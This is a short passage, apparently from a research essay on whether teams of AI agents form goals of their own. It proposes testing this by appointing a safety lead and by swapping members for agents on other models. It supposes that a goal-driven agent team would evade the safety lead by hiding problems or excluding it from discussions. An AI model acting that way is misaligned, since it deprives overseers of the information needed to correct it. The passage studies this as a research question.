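Appointing a safety lead partly tests whether a team has a firm goal of its own. A team with such a goal should try to get around the lead, for instance by hiding problems or leaving it out of discussions, but mostly the teams' safety improved instead. However, the lead is also a member of the team, so appointing one may change the group's goal rather than restrain the group. A stronger test would be to replace the members of a consultancy one at a time with agents running on other models, while keeping its rules and records. If the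 consultancy kept favouring the same kind of proposal, and found new ways to produce it when its usual ones stopped working, we might predict its next move better by treating the organisation as having a single goal than from anything we knew about its members.
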